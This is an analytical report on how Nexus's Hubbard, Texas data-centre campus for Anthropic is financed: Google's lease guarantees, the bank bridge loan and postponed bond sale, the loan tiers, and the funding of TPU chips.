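A small reduction in the interest rate saves a lot on a loan this large. If Google's support lowers the rate on $14 billion by two percentage points:

$14 billion × 2% = $280 million a year

The saving shrinks as Nexus repays the debt, and would total about $2.2 billion if Nexus repaid the principal in equal amounts over 15 years. The two-point figure is an assumption, and the real benefit may be larger, because the banks might have refused to lend this much without Google's guarantee.

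Google's stake is harder to value because it is a fifth of what the project is worth after its debts. If the finished campus is worth $20 billion and the project owes $16 billion, Google's share is worth $800 million, but with the same debt it falls to $200 million if the campus is worth only $17 billion.

Google could lose far more than that. The table assumes that Google guarantees $1.6 billion a year for 15 years and that Anthropic defaults after three years, with $19.2 billion still owed.

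| What Google does with the campus | Google's loss |
|---|---|
| Leaves it empty for a year, then uses or relets it at full value | $1.6 billion |
| Leaves it empty for a year, then relets it at 70% of the old rent | $6.9 billion |
| Never finds a use for it | $19.2 billion |

An $800 million stake would cover the risk of a $6.9 billion loss only if the chance of default were below about 12%. Google also expects to profit from the chips. According to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Google has calculated internally that future TPU revenue will far exceed the cost of its guarantees.

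Alphabet's accounts suggest that it considers large losses unlikely. At the end of June 2026 it could have owed up to $43.8 billion under its data-centre guarantees, but it valued the obligation at $815 million, or 1.9% of the maximum. At the same rate, Alphabet would value its obligation for 15 years of guaranteed payments at Hubbard at about $450 million, less than the $800 million stake in the example. The $815 million depends on Alphabet's own estimates of how likely the tenants are to default and how much it could recover, and changes in those estimates affect its reported profit.

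### Google's guarantees at other sites

Most of Google's earlier guarantees supported Fluidstack. In many of these deals, Fluidstack leases a data centre, fills it with TPUs and rents the computing to Anthropic. 张 reports that Google's executives focus on the risk that the final customer, rather than Fluidstack, will fail. Google therefore depended on Anthropic before it guaranteed any of Anthropic's own leases.

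The size of Google's guarantee varies widely. At TeraWulf's New York campus, Google backs $3.2 billion of lease obligations on contracts worth $6.7 billion, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, a law firm that worked on the financing. In return, Google received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. At Abernathy, Texas, Google backs only $1.3 billion of a 25-year commitment worth $9.5 billion, the firm writes in *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. Both guarantees are tied to the projects' borrowing, which supports the idea that Google guarantees only as much of the rent as lenders need.

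Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana has the strongest guarantee of the group. Google guarantees the whole 15-year base term of Fluidstack's $7 billion lease, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). 张 adds that a major construction delay does not allow either side to withdraw, that Hut 8 gave Google no share rights, and that people familiar with the deal do not expect Google to repeat it. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Hut 8* that the bonds were rated BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating.

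Fluidstack is also the tenant at Cipher Mining's Barber Lake project in Texas, and Cipher gave Google rights to 5.4% of its shares. But Fitch rated the project's bonds BB-minus, three steps lower than River Bend's, because it doubted that Cipher could finish on time. The bonds pay 7.125%, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025). On $14 billion, the difference between Cipher's interest rate and Hut 8's would come to about $130 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the companies sold the bonds six months apart and Hut 8's run 12 years longer.

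A high-yield rating may raise the interest rate only slightly. New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project* describes $5.7 billion of high-yield debt at 6.25%, a little above River Bend's rate. Google guarantees the lease there as well. Longport reports that Citigroup compared three Fluidstack projects with Google's support and found credit quality ranging from investment grade to nearly junk. Credit quality depended on rent discounts, the tenant's rights to leave and whether the construction contract capped the cost.

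TeraWulf's planned campus at Hawesville, Kentucky, is the best comparison for Hubbard, because Anthropic is the direct tenant. Anthropic has signed 20-year leases there, worth about $19 billion, for 401 megawatts of computing. Google had agreed to guarantee them by early November, according to *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026). TeraWulf still plans to finance the campus with about $1 billion of its own money and about $5 billion of high-yield bonds. *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (The News International, 2026) also reports the planned bond sale.

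If Hubbard's guarantee also ends once Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating, the lenders could lose Google's support with more than a decade of the lease left. Anthropic would be a safer tenant by then, but companies can lose such ratings. Unless the contract revived the guarantee after a downgrade, the lenders would then have a riskier tenant and no guarantor.

### The total in Alphabet's filings

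Alphabet publishes the total each quarter but does not name the tenants or developers. The December figure for power equipment comes from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Alphabet's annual accounts. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) gives the September 2025 figure, and the rest come from 张 and Sean.

| Date | Signed data-centre guarantees | Promised but not yet signed | Power-equipment guarantees |
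|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $6.5 billion | – | – |
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | – | $5.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $24.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $48.0 billion | $27.7 billion | $22.8 billion |

The power-equipment guarantees mainly help suppliers order the machines needed to provide electricity that Alphabet itself plans to buy, so Hubbard's power contracts probably belong in the first column. Of the $27.7 billion in promised guarantees, $10 billion is for Crux AI, Alphabet's computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

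Nexus completed its financing in August, but Alphabet's signed guarantees grew by only $4.2 billion between the end of June and the end of September. If Google signed the Hubbard guarantee during that quarter, the guarantee is probably no more than a few billion dollars, unless other guarantees shrank at the same time. Google may instead have signed it before July, in which case the June total already includes it. The guarantee could also still be among the unsigned promises, but that is less likely, since banks would normally want a signed guarantee before committing $15 billion.

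### Whether the guarantees concentrate risk

Bloomberg's account of the Hubbard deal raised the concern that guarantees like Google's put the risk of many projects on a few companies. Lenders in Texas, New York and Louisiana all rely on Google, and many also rely indirectly on Anthropic, though their loans may appear separate. Anubhav Arora, a Fitch analyst, acknowledged that the agency depends heavily on Google's guarantees when it rates such projects investment grade. If Anthropic failed, Google could face claims at several sites at once, while its shares in Anthropic lost value and its largest TPU projects lost their customer.

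Jordan Chalfin of the credit research firm CreditSights is less worried. He argues that the published total is the most Google could lose, and that Google can usually take over a defaulting tenant's space for itself or its customers, or sublet it. The exposure also falls as tenants pay their rent. Google can also afford large claims, since its operations brought in more than $185 billion of cash in the year to June 2026. Even if every tenant covered by the $48 billion defaulted and Google paid that sum over 15 years, it would pay about $3.2 billion a year, less than 2% of that cash.

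Chalfin's argument is convincing if Anthropic fails for reasons of its own, such as losing customers to a competitor. Other AI companies would still want computing, and Google might be glad to get a finished campus with its own power plant. The argument is much weaker if Anthropic fails because demand for AI has fallen. Google would then be trying to fill Hubbard when other landlords also had empty buildings. It would have plenty of other space too, because by September it had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. Google also has less spare cash than you might expect from its income, because in the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $4.8 billion more on equipment and buildings than its operations brought in.

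Google could probably survive even that, so the banks lending to the Hubbard project have good reason to value its guarantee. The guarantee's main weakness is that it may not apply at certain times, such as during construction or after an early release. The lenders would then depend on Nexus finishing the campus or on Anthropic's own credit.

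## The construction loans and the postponed bond sale

In September 2025 Nexus was discussing a loan of about $150 million against its land at Hubbard. Eleven months later it had arranged about $16 billion. Most of that is a short-term bank loan, which the banks planned to start replacing with high-yield bonds in September 2026. Bloomberg reported on 28 October that the banks had postponed a $5–7 billion bond sale because of a Texas hold on new data-centre projects. The cause was probably the governor's pause on air permits, which Nexus needs for its turbines, rather than his audit of grid connections.

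### Eagle Point's early loans

The first plan was for a senior loan secured by the land, so Eagle Point could have taken and sold the site if Nexus failed to repay. Octus found a securities filing that listed an Eagle Point loan to Nexus with interest at three-month SOFR plus 11% as of 31 December 2025. SOFR is a benchmark based on what firms pay to borrow cash overnight against US government bonds, and the three-month version sets a loan's rate for a quarter at a time. Three-month SOFR was a little under 4% at the time, so Nexus was paying close to 15% a year. Interest at that rate would be about $22 million a year on $150 million, although the loan in the filing may have been a different size.

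The uncertain value of the land probably explains why the rate looks high for a secured loan. Hill County appraised most of the land for Project Aquila, another planned data centre, at $7,100 an acre, but Aquila's developer agreed to pay $100,000 an acre. 2,900 acres at Hubbard would be worth about $21 million at the appraised value and $290 million at the developer's price. The land could therefore cover a $150 million loan only if somebody still wanted to build a data centre on it.

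In March 2026, Eagle Point announced a second senior loan, to a Nexus subsidiary called Nexus Apex Holdings. Eagle Point called both loans "nine-figure", which means at least $100 million each. It said its equipment-finance team had helped assess them, so Nexus's gas engines were probably part of the security. The engines would be better security than the land because other developers are waiting for engines and could install these elsewhere.

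Nexus's chief executive later credited Eagle Point with four financings. The two senior loans and the August loan account for three of them. The fourth may have been an increase in one of the earlier loans, because the two companies enlarged and restructured the borrowing several times.

### The bank package and the final investment decision

The banks' $15 billion consists of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit line, which must be about $1 billion if the total is exact. Nexus can borrow from the revolving line, repay it and borrow again, up to a limit. BTW Media explains that large campuses spend unevenly as equipment arrives, and a revolving line can cover the gaps. The interest rate, repayment date and conditions of both parts are not public.

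The Wall Street Journal's report of the talks suggested that an announcement could come soon, possibly the same day, according to Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre*. On 19 August Eagle Point announced the holding-company loan of about $1.3 billion. The other investors in that loan and their shares are not public.

With that loan, Nexus reached its final investment decision on the first phase. The banks announced nothing themselves, but they had probably signed by then, because Nexus could hardly have committed to building without their $15 billion.

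Some of the $1.3 billion may have gone to repay Eagle Point's own earlier loans. Banks lending $15 billion would want the first claim on the land and the engines, and Eagle Point already held claims on at least some of those assets. Repaying Eagle Point would have been the simplest way to clear its claims. If that happened, the August loan provided less new money than its full amount.

### Who gets paid first, and who loses first

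Once the campus is open, Anthropic's rent and power payments go to the project company, which owns the buildings and the plant. After paying its running costs and the senior lenders, the project company can pass what is left to the holding company, which pays the investors in the $1.3 billion loan before it pays the owners.

The holding-company lenders are in a weak position because their borrower owns no buildings. Its main asset is its shares in the project company, which have value only after the project has paid its own debts.

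The table shows what happens if yearly income is $200 million or $400 million lower than expected. The contracts are private, so all the figures are assumptions. They include $2.2 billion of normal income, 15 years of equal payments on $15 billion at 6.5%, and 12% interest on the holding-company loan.

| Millions of dollars a year | Full income | $200 million short | $400 million short |
|---|---|---|---|
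| Income | 2,200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Running costs | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Senior lenders, owed 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Holding-company lenders, owed 156 | 156 | 100 | 0 |
| Owners | 144 | 0 | 0 |

A $200 million shortfall is only 9% of income, but it eliminates the owners' profit and more than a third of the holding-company lenders' interest. The senior lenders still receive everything they are owed unless the shortfall exceeds $300 million.

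In practice the holding-company lenders might receive nothing in the middle case. Senior loans usually stop a project from passing money to its holding company when its income after running costs falls too close to its debt payments. A typical contract might require income of 1.15 times the payments. With a $200 million shortfall, the project would have only 1.06 times, so it would have to keep the remaining $100 million in reserve.

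The same order applies if the lenders have to sell the campus. If it sold for $15.5 billion while the project still owed the senior lenders $15 billion, the holding-company lenders would recover $500 million of their $1.3 billion. If it sold for $12 billion, the holding-company lenders would get nothing and the senior lenders would lose a fifth of their money.

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an idea of how much extra investors charge for being repaid later. It describes the separate debt that pays for Anthropic's TPUs, where $24 billion of senior notes pay 5.75% and $4.5 billion of junior notes pay 8.5%. The senior notes also have a guarantee from Broadcom, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects both earlier repayment and the guarantee. The junior investors at Hubbard also face construction risk and would probably want more than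 8.5%.

The campus earns no rent until the first building opens, so lenders' interest during construction usually comes out of the borrowed money. The risk at this stage is that the campus costs more than planned, in which case the owners have to supply the extra money themselves or ask the lenders for it.

### From over $5 billion to about $16 billion

In March 2026 the first phase was expected to cost over $5 billion for about 500 megawatts, according to a Coinlive report citing the Financial Times. The August figure is the size of a financing package rather than a cost estimate. The package's two loans total $16.3 billion. The project could cost more than that if the owners are also putting in cash, or less if Nexus never uses the whole revolving credit line.

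That difference is too small to explain a threefold increase. The larger first phase explains much more, since the plan grew from about 500 megawatts to a plant that could support roughly 940 megawatts of computing. The cost of the plant probably accounts for a large share of the rest, if the March estimate left it out. Interest would add about $1 billion if Nexus draws the $14 billion evenly over two years at 7%, and two years of interest on the holding-company loan at 12% adds about $300 million.

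The table puts these together. Every row is an inference.

| Part of the $16.3 billion | Basis | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | March's $10 million per megawatt, for 940 megawatts | 9.4 |
| Power plant | Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing | 4.7 |
| Interest during construction | Two years, as above | 1.3 |
| Fees, reserves and unused credit | Whatever remains | 0.9 |

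The last row is the remainder, so the rows necessarily add up to the total. The size of that remainder supports this breakdown, because it is small and about right for fees and reserves.

The weakest assumption is that the March figure excluded the plant. The campus was already going to generate its own power, so the $5 billion may have covered some engines. If the $4.7 billion is not counted as a separate addition, the other parts would leave more than $5 billion unexplained, and higher prices or a more expensive design would have to account for some of it.

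Borrowing for other data centres suggests that a large overrun is less likely. Epoch AI lists five where Google supports Fluidstack's rent. Their developers borrowed $15.2 billion in total for 1,428 megawatts of computing, or $10.6 million per megawatt, with individual projects ranging from under $8 million to just over $13 million. Hubbard's package, after subtracting the plant, comes to about $12.3 million per megawatt, which is within that range but near the top. Nexus is borrowing about as much for one campus as the other developers borrowed for all five.

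### The plan to replace the bank loan

A bridge loan lets a developer start building before it has arranged long-term debt, and the banks that make the loan expect to be repaid soon with other investors' money. In early August the Financial Times reported that the Morgan Stanley group wanted to refinance the Hubbard debt as soon as Nexus had drawn the loans. 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？* reports that the banks expected to split the debt into several bonds and place some of it in the leveraged-loan market, where funds buy loans to riskier companies. At $5–7 billion, the September sale would have replaced a third to a half of the bridge loan.

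Developers usually sell such bonds under Rule 144A, an American securities rule. According to The Information, the developer sells the bonds to investment banks, which immediately resell them to large institutions. The bonds do not have to be registered for public sale, but the institutions can still trade them with each other. The bond market is also bigger than the bank loan market, so a developer can raise more at once and often pay less.

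The banks also had reason to sell the Hubbard debt quickly, since a sale would free them to lend to new projects. Several large banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centres leased to Oracle, and some had paid other investors to take on part of the risk, 董 reports.

Banks normally share a loan like this. S&P Global (2026) cites a $6.92 billion loan to the data-centre company QTS, which 11 lenders shared. If 11 banks split the Hubbard package equally, each would provide nearly $1.4 billion, a large amount to lend to a first-time developer.

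Nexus needed a credit rating before it could sell the bonds, and investors expected a speculative one. According to 董, Google's support takes effect only when the data centre is complete. Bondholders would therefore bear the cost of delays and overruns. The power plant adds to the difficulty because investors have to judge it and the data centre in the same deal. 董 notes that Project Walleye, a Meta project with its own power, had to offer investors a higher return for that reason.

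### What similar bonds pay

Two bond sales give a rough range for the interest rate Hubbard might have paid. In June 2026 Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner, offered $810 million of high-yield bonds at about 6.25% to finish a 100-megawatt data centre in West Texas. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* that Amazon will lease the site for 15 years. At Lake Mariner, the TeraWulf campus in New York where Google backs Fluidstack's rent, $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest.

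Lake Mariner is the closer match to Hubbard because its investors also depend on an unfinished campus and on Google's conditional support. Epoch AI thinks both risks help explain Lake Mariner's higher rate. Hubbard also carries the risks of a power plant and a developer that has never finished a campus.

Size is another disadvantage. Morgan Stanley had led a similar sale for the Fluidstack and TeraWulf site at Abernathy, Texas, but it was for only $1.28 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Investors will buy much bigger deals when the company behind them is strong enough. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that Meta was arranging about $13 billion for a campus in El Paso. Meta later sold $12.55 billion of bonds at 7.5% for a West Texas data centre, presumably the same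 one. If a Meta-backed project pays that much, Hubbard would probably have had to pay about 8%.

An 8% rate would raise the yearly payments on $15 billion from about $1.6 billion to about $1.75 billion, enough to wipe out the owners' $144 million profit in the earlier example even if Anthropic paid in full.

### Why the September sale did not happen

By then, Governor Abbott had imposed two holds on data centres, the August halt to new grid connections during ERCOT's audit and the September pause on air permits. "A hold on new projects" could refer to either.

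#### The grid audit

The audit does not explain the delay well. Nexus does not plan to connect Hubbard to the grid, so it was not waiting for ERCOT's approval. A freeze on grid connections could make Hubbard more valuable, because rival campuses would open later and tenants would have fewer alternatives.

The timing is also wrong, because Abbott ordered the audit before the press learned of the plan to sell the debt. The news digest *8.5.26* (datacenterfervor, 2026) carried both headlines on the same day. Two weeks later, Eagle Point and its partners went ahead with $1.3 billion of the riskiest debt in the project, and Bloomberg was still reporting that a high-yield bond sale was possible later in the year. Investors in the September bonds would have known about the audit from the start.

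In a research report of 17 August, Morgan Stanley's own analysts said the audit was more likely to disrupt timing than to cause a collapse in demand, according to *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were more worried about local opposition, which they said grows faster than a project's size. The analysts work separately from the bank's lending staff, but bond buyers read research like this.

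The audit could still have put some buyers off. A fund choosing between dozens of data-centre bonds may avoid Texas until the rules are settled, without checking which projects need the grid. A careful buyer might also worry about finding a new tenant if Anthropic left, since some tenants would want a grid connection as backup. Texas lawmakers could also extend the new rules to off-grid campuses in 2027. These are reasons to ask for a higher interest rate, but they do not readily explain why the banks stopped the sale altogether.

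#### The pause on air permits

The September pause affected Hubbard directly, because Nexus was still waiting for a permit for the turbines that would power about three of the four buildings.

Bond buyers would have known in August that this permit was pending. A pending permit is a normal construction risk, and investors can estimate how long the state will take. They could no longer do so once Abbott stopped the process.

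The permit also affects how much protection Google gives the bondholders. If Google's support for each building starts only when that building is finished and its lease begins, a late permit would delay both Anthropic's rent and Google's guarantee. In the meantime, the bondholders would be owed interest backed only by an unfinished campus.

The dates also fit. The permit pause came about six weeks before the 3 November election, in the second half of September, just when the banks had planned to sell the bonds. A rating agency would have found it hard to rate them, and the banks' lawyers would have had to warn buyers that most of the campus's power supply was on hold. The reported reason therefore more likely refers to the permit pause, which is a convincing reason to postpone the sale.

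#### Falling AI shares and too many bonds

Bankers have an incentive to blame Texas even if demand was weak, because admitting weak demand would make the bonds harder to sell later.

The clearest signs that the market had worsened came after September. *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026) reported on 15 October that three data-centre and energy companies (AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy) had, in the past week, paused or cancelled plans to list their shares. Reuters reported that technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November, partly because investors were worried about how AI companies would pay for their projects. These later events cannot explain why the banks missed a September date, unless the banks had already seen demand weakening.

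They could explain why the bond sale did not take place in October. A $5 billion debt deal for Volta, which is developing an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, shows how cautious lenders had become. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that when banks marketed the debt in mid-October, it carried high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings. The Norwegian project does not depend on Texas permits, so lenders evidently had concerns beyond Abbott.

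A lot of similar debt was also for sale. Crusoe, another AI infrastructure company, had signed about $5.5 billion of credit and bridge loans led by Morgan Stanley and expected to replace those bridge loans with bonds, Octus reports. TeraWulf was preparing a multibillion-dollar debt sale for its Kentucky campus. Many funds limit their holdings of debt that depends on one company, and by autumn some may have had as much exposure to Anthropic and Google as they wanted.

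But the bond market stayed open to Anthropic's landlords. TeraWulf has gone ahead with plans for about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for a project in Kentucky, which has the same tenant and guarantor as Hubbard. Weak demand alone doesn't easily explain why Hubbard would have to wait longer.

The permit pause probably stopped the September sale, and the weaker market gave the banks less reason to reschedule it quickly. TCEQ began approving permits again on 16 November, but the permit for Nexus's turbines was still pending. There was no public sign of a bond sale by early December. If Nexus gets its turbine permit and the banks still cannot sell the bonds at an acceptable price, the market was a bigger part of the problem than it now seems.

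### What the delay costs

The delay alone should not stop construction. The banks committed the bridge loan before the bond sale, and the bonds were meant to repay that loan, not to raise a second $5–7 billion for construction. As long as Nexus meets the loan's conditions, the banks must keep lending.

The turbine permit could affect those conditions. Construction lenders usually release money in stages, after an engineer has checked the work and the developer has shown that it holds the necessary permits. The banks could therefore hold back money for installing the turbines while Nexus kept drawing money for HB1 and the engines. In that case, the missing permit would slow construction even if the bond sale went ahead.

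The immediate drawback for the banks is that they cannot use the money elsewhere. They earn interest on the amount Nexus has drawn and usually a smaller fee on the rest, but regulators require them to hold capital against both. In late October, two months after the final investment decision, Nexus had probably drawn only a small part of the $14 billion.

The banks could lose more if interest rates on this kind of debt rise. Bridge lenders often promise the developer a maximum rate on the bonds that will replace the loan. If investors demand a higher rate, the banks have to sell the bonds at a discount and pay the difference. For example, if the maximum were 7% and investors demanded 8%, a five-year bond would sell for about 96% of its face value, and the banks would lose about $240 million on $6 billion of bonds. It is not known whether the Hubbard loan has such a limit.

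Nexus may save money at first by postponing the bond sale. It can draw the bridge loan as its bills arrive, whereas a bond sale brings in all the money at once. If Nexus sold $6 billion of bonds at 7% and earned 4% on the cash, holding all of it unspent for a year would cost $180 million. The saving shrinks as Nexus draws more of the loan, and bridge loans usually get more expensive the longer they last.

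The serious risk for Nexus comes when the bridge loan falls due. Bridge loans often last a year or two, sometimes with extensions. HB2 should be finished in January 2028, and Cleanview expects the fourth building only in 2029. Nexus may therefore have to refinance most of the $14 billion before the campus is collecting its full rent. If it cannot sell bonds then, it would have to persuade the same banks to extend a loan they wanted to sell in September 2026.

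## Google's chips and its investment in Anthropic

The $16 billion that Nexus arranged pays for buildings and a power plant but not for the AI chips, which will probably cost about twice as much. Epoch AI found that investors had committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems totaling more than 1 gigawatt of capacity. At that price, chips for the roughly 940 megawatts of computing that the Hubbard plant could support would cost up to $32 billion. Google profits from sales of those chips and owns part of Anthropic, but it also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

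### What TPUs need from a building

Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. A GPU contains thousands of small processors that programmers can use for many kinds of work, from drawing video games to simulating the weather. Google designed the TPU for the narrower job of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes up most of an AI model's computing time. A TPU does this on a grid of multipliers that pass results straight to their neighbours, so it fetches data from memory less often and saves energy. Lenders, however, would have fewer possible buyers for a repossessed TPU than for a GPU.

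Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Each rack of Ironwood, the TPU generation that Google announced in 2025, holds 64 chips, and Google can join 144 racks into a "pod" of 9,216 chips that works almost like one machine. Google said a full pod uses nearly 10 megawatts. That is about 70 kilowatts a rack, perhaps ten times what an ordinary server rack uses.

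Air cannot practically remove so much heat from one cabinet, so Google cools the chips with liquid. The Hubbard buildings will need pipes to every rack, strong floors and enough space to keep a pod's racks close together. Nvidia's largest GPU systems also need liquid cooling, so a later tenant could probably convert the halls, but those systems need even more power per rack, and the tenant might have to replace much of the piping and cabling. The campus's water use will depend partly on whether the equipment outside the buildings relies on evaporation, which liquid cooling inside does not rule out.

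### From a $300 million stake to a $40 billion pledge

Google bought roughly 10% of Anthropic for $300 million in 2023 and invested another $2 billion soon afterwards, according to Tolomia. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a much larger deal to use up to a million Google TPUs. Anthropic valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026.

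On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates the total at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at five. The lower figure describes what Broadcom will supply, so the higher one may include other capacity from Google.

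Hubbard's chips are more likely to come under the April agreement than the October one, because Anthropic expected the capacity from the October agreement during 2026, and the first Hubbard building is not expected to be complete until October 2027.

Google also pledged in April to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. The contract behind the pledge became public in October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement signed in March under which Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but had requested none by the end of June.

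That adds up to $30 billion, not the announced $40 billion. The subtitle of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the money that depends on revenue targets at $30 billion, which would bring the total to $40 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives some support for the $20 billion figure, reporting that Alphabet's filings mention a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company". It is unclear what accounts for the other $10 billion.

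Anthropic has to meet targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months to receive the Google funding tied to them, and Google can defer that funding. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. But if sales fell badly enough to put the Hubbard rent at risk, Anthropic might also miss them. Landlords and lenders would then have more reason to rely on Google's guarantee than on its investment.

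Google's agreement limits its ownership of Anthropic to 14.99%, although Google can waive the limit. Its shares are non-voting, a class whose holders Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as "primarily strategic business partners". The stake is still very valuable. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that all of Alphabet's holdings in private companies equal about 31% of its revenue, or roughly $125 billion, which is the most the Anthropic shares could be worth on Alphabet's books.

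### Google's cloud and the Hubbard lease

Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways. It rents them in Google's cloud, where Google runs the machines in its own buildings, or it leases the chips and puts them in a building rented from someone else. Anthropic calls the second approach "Anthropic Direct", according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its first such site began operating in 2026, and Hubbard appears to follow the same model.

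| | Google's cloud | Hubbard |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the building | Google | Nexus |
| Who provides the chips | Google | Probably Broadcom or a company that it helps finance |
| Who arranges the electricity | Google | Nexus, under power contracts with Anthropic |
| If the building is ready before the chips | Google has an empty building | Anthropic may owe rent on an empty building |
| If Anthropic needs less computing | Anthropic still owes a minimum amount | Anthropic still owes rent for the building and chips |

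Anthropic must spend at least about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud by July 2033, up from the $114.5 billion in the first version of its prospectus. If it spends less, it must pay the shortfall, as it says in the sentence quoted in the headline of Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that payments fall due as Google delivers the capacity, so Google cannot collect money for capacity it has not delivered. Anthropic can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem.

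At Hubbard, Anthropic takes on more of the work and in return can choose which chips to buy and when. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's strategy as securing data centres early "while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". Anthropic usually orders computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. For HB1, which opens in October 2027, it would have ordered between April and October 2026, so it has probably already chosen the chips.

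The later buildings are less certain to use Google's TPUs. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and its Broadcom leases last five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20. If the Hubbard contracts also last 20 years, the buildings could hold four successive generations of equipment, and only the first has to be TPUs.

According to Global Data Center Hub's account of Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic pays the fuel cost, with no upper limit, at some planned sites with their own gas plants. The prospectus does not appear to name the sites, but the description fits Hubbard. At the 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, each $1 rise in the price of a million Btu of gas would add about $92 million a year to Anthropic's cost of supplying the full first phase.

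### How many TPUs could 500 megawatts run?

Neither Anthropic nor Nexus has published a chip count, but Google's figure for an Ironwood pod allows an estimate. Dividing 10 megawatts by 9,216 chips gives 1.085 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rack. With the same power usage effectiveness as before, 1.25:

500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 ÷ 1.085 kilowatts per chip = about 369,000 chips

That is 40 full pods. The answer depends on what the 500 megawatts measures and on which chips Anthropic installs, as the table shows.

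| Assumption | Computing power per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 megawatts reach the computers | 1.085 kilowatts | 461,000 |
| The whole site draws 500 megawatts | 1.085 kilowatts | 369,000 |
| The same, with 20% more power for storage and networks | 1.30 kilowatts | 307,000 |
| The same site, with a more powerful later chip | 2 kilowatts | 200,000 |

The estimate of 369,000 chips at Hubbard is roughly consistent with the October 2025 agreement, under which Anthropic expected up to a million chips and "well over" a gigawatt of power. If a million chips used exactly 1 gigawatt, each would need 1 kilowatt, and 500 megawatts would support 500,000 chips. A higher total means more power per chip and therefore fewer chips at Hubbard. The estimate of 369,000 corresponds to 1.36 gigawatts for a million chips, which fits Anthropic's wording. The comparison is only approximate because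 Anthropic gave a maximum number of chips and a minimum amount of power, and did not specify whether the power included cooling.

A reasonable range for Ironwood chips is therefore 300,000 to 460,000. The campus will probably receive a later generation, for which the 2 kilowatts in the last row is an assumption. Fewer chips would not necessarily mean less computing, because designers usually allow a chip to use more power when it does more work.

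These numbers are for the March 2026 plan. The larger first phase, with 940 megawatts for computing, could run about 860,000 Ironwood chips, or 470,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. At the higher count, Hubbard would hold almost as many TPUs as Anthropic's October agreement covers.

### Who finances the chips

#### The Apollo and Blackstone package

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led the $34.5 billion financing package that Epoch AI describes. A new company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the equipment backing it.

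If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. If a sale does not raise enough, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on the $30 billion of senior debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection.

None of this package appears to pay for chips at Hubbard. Epoch AI matches it with the five Fluidstack sites that Google supports, which have more than enough room for the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the destinations as New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Two of the Fluidstack sites, Abernathy and Barber Lake, are in Texas, so "Texas" need not mean Hubbard. The schedule also suggests that the money is for other sites, because AI XPV Platform expects to have spent about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, before Nexus plans to finish any building.

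#### Broadcom's lease and loan

Under a separate deal with Broadcom, Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) summarises the Reuters report on these terms.

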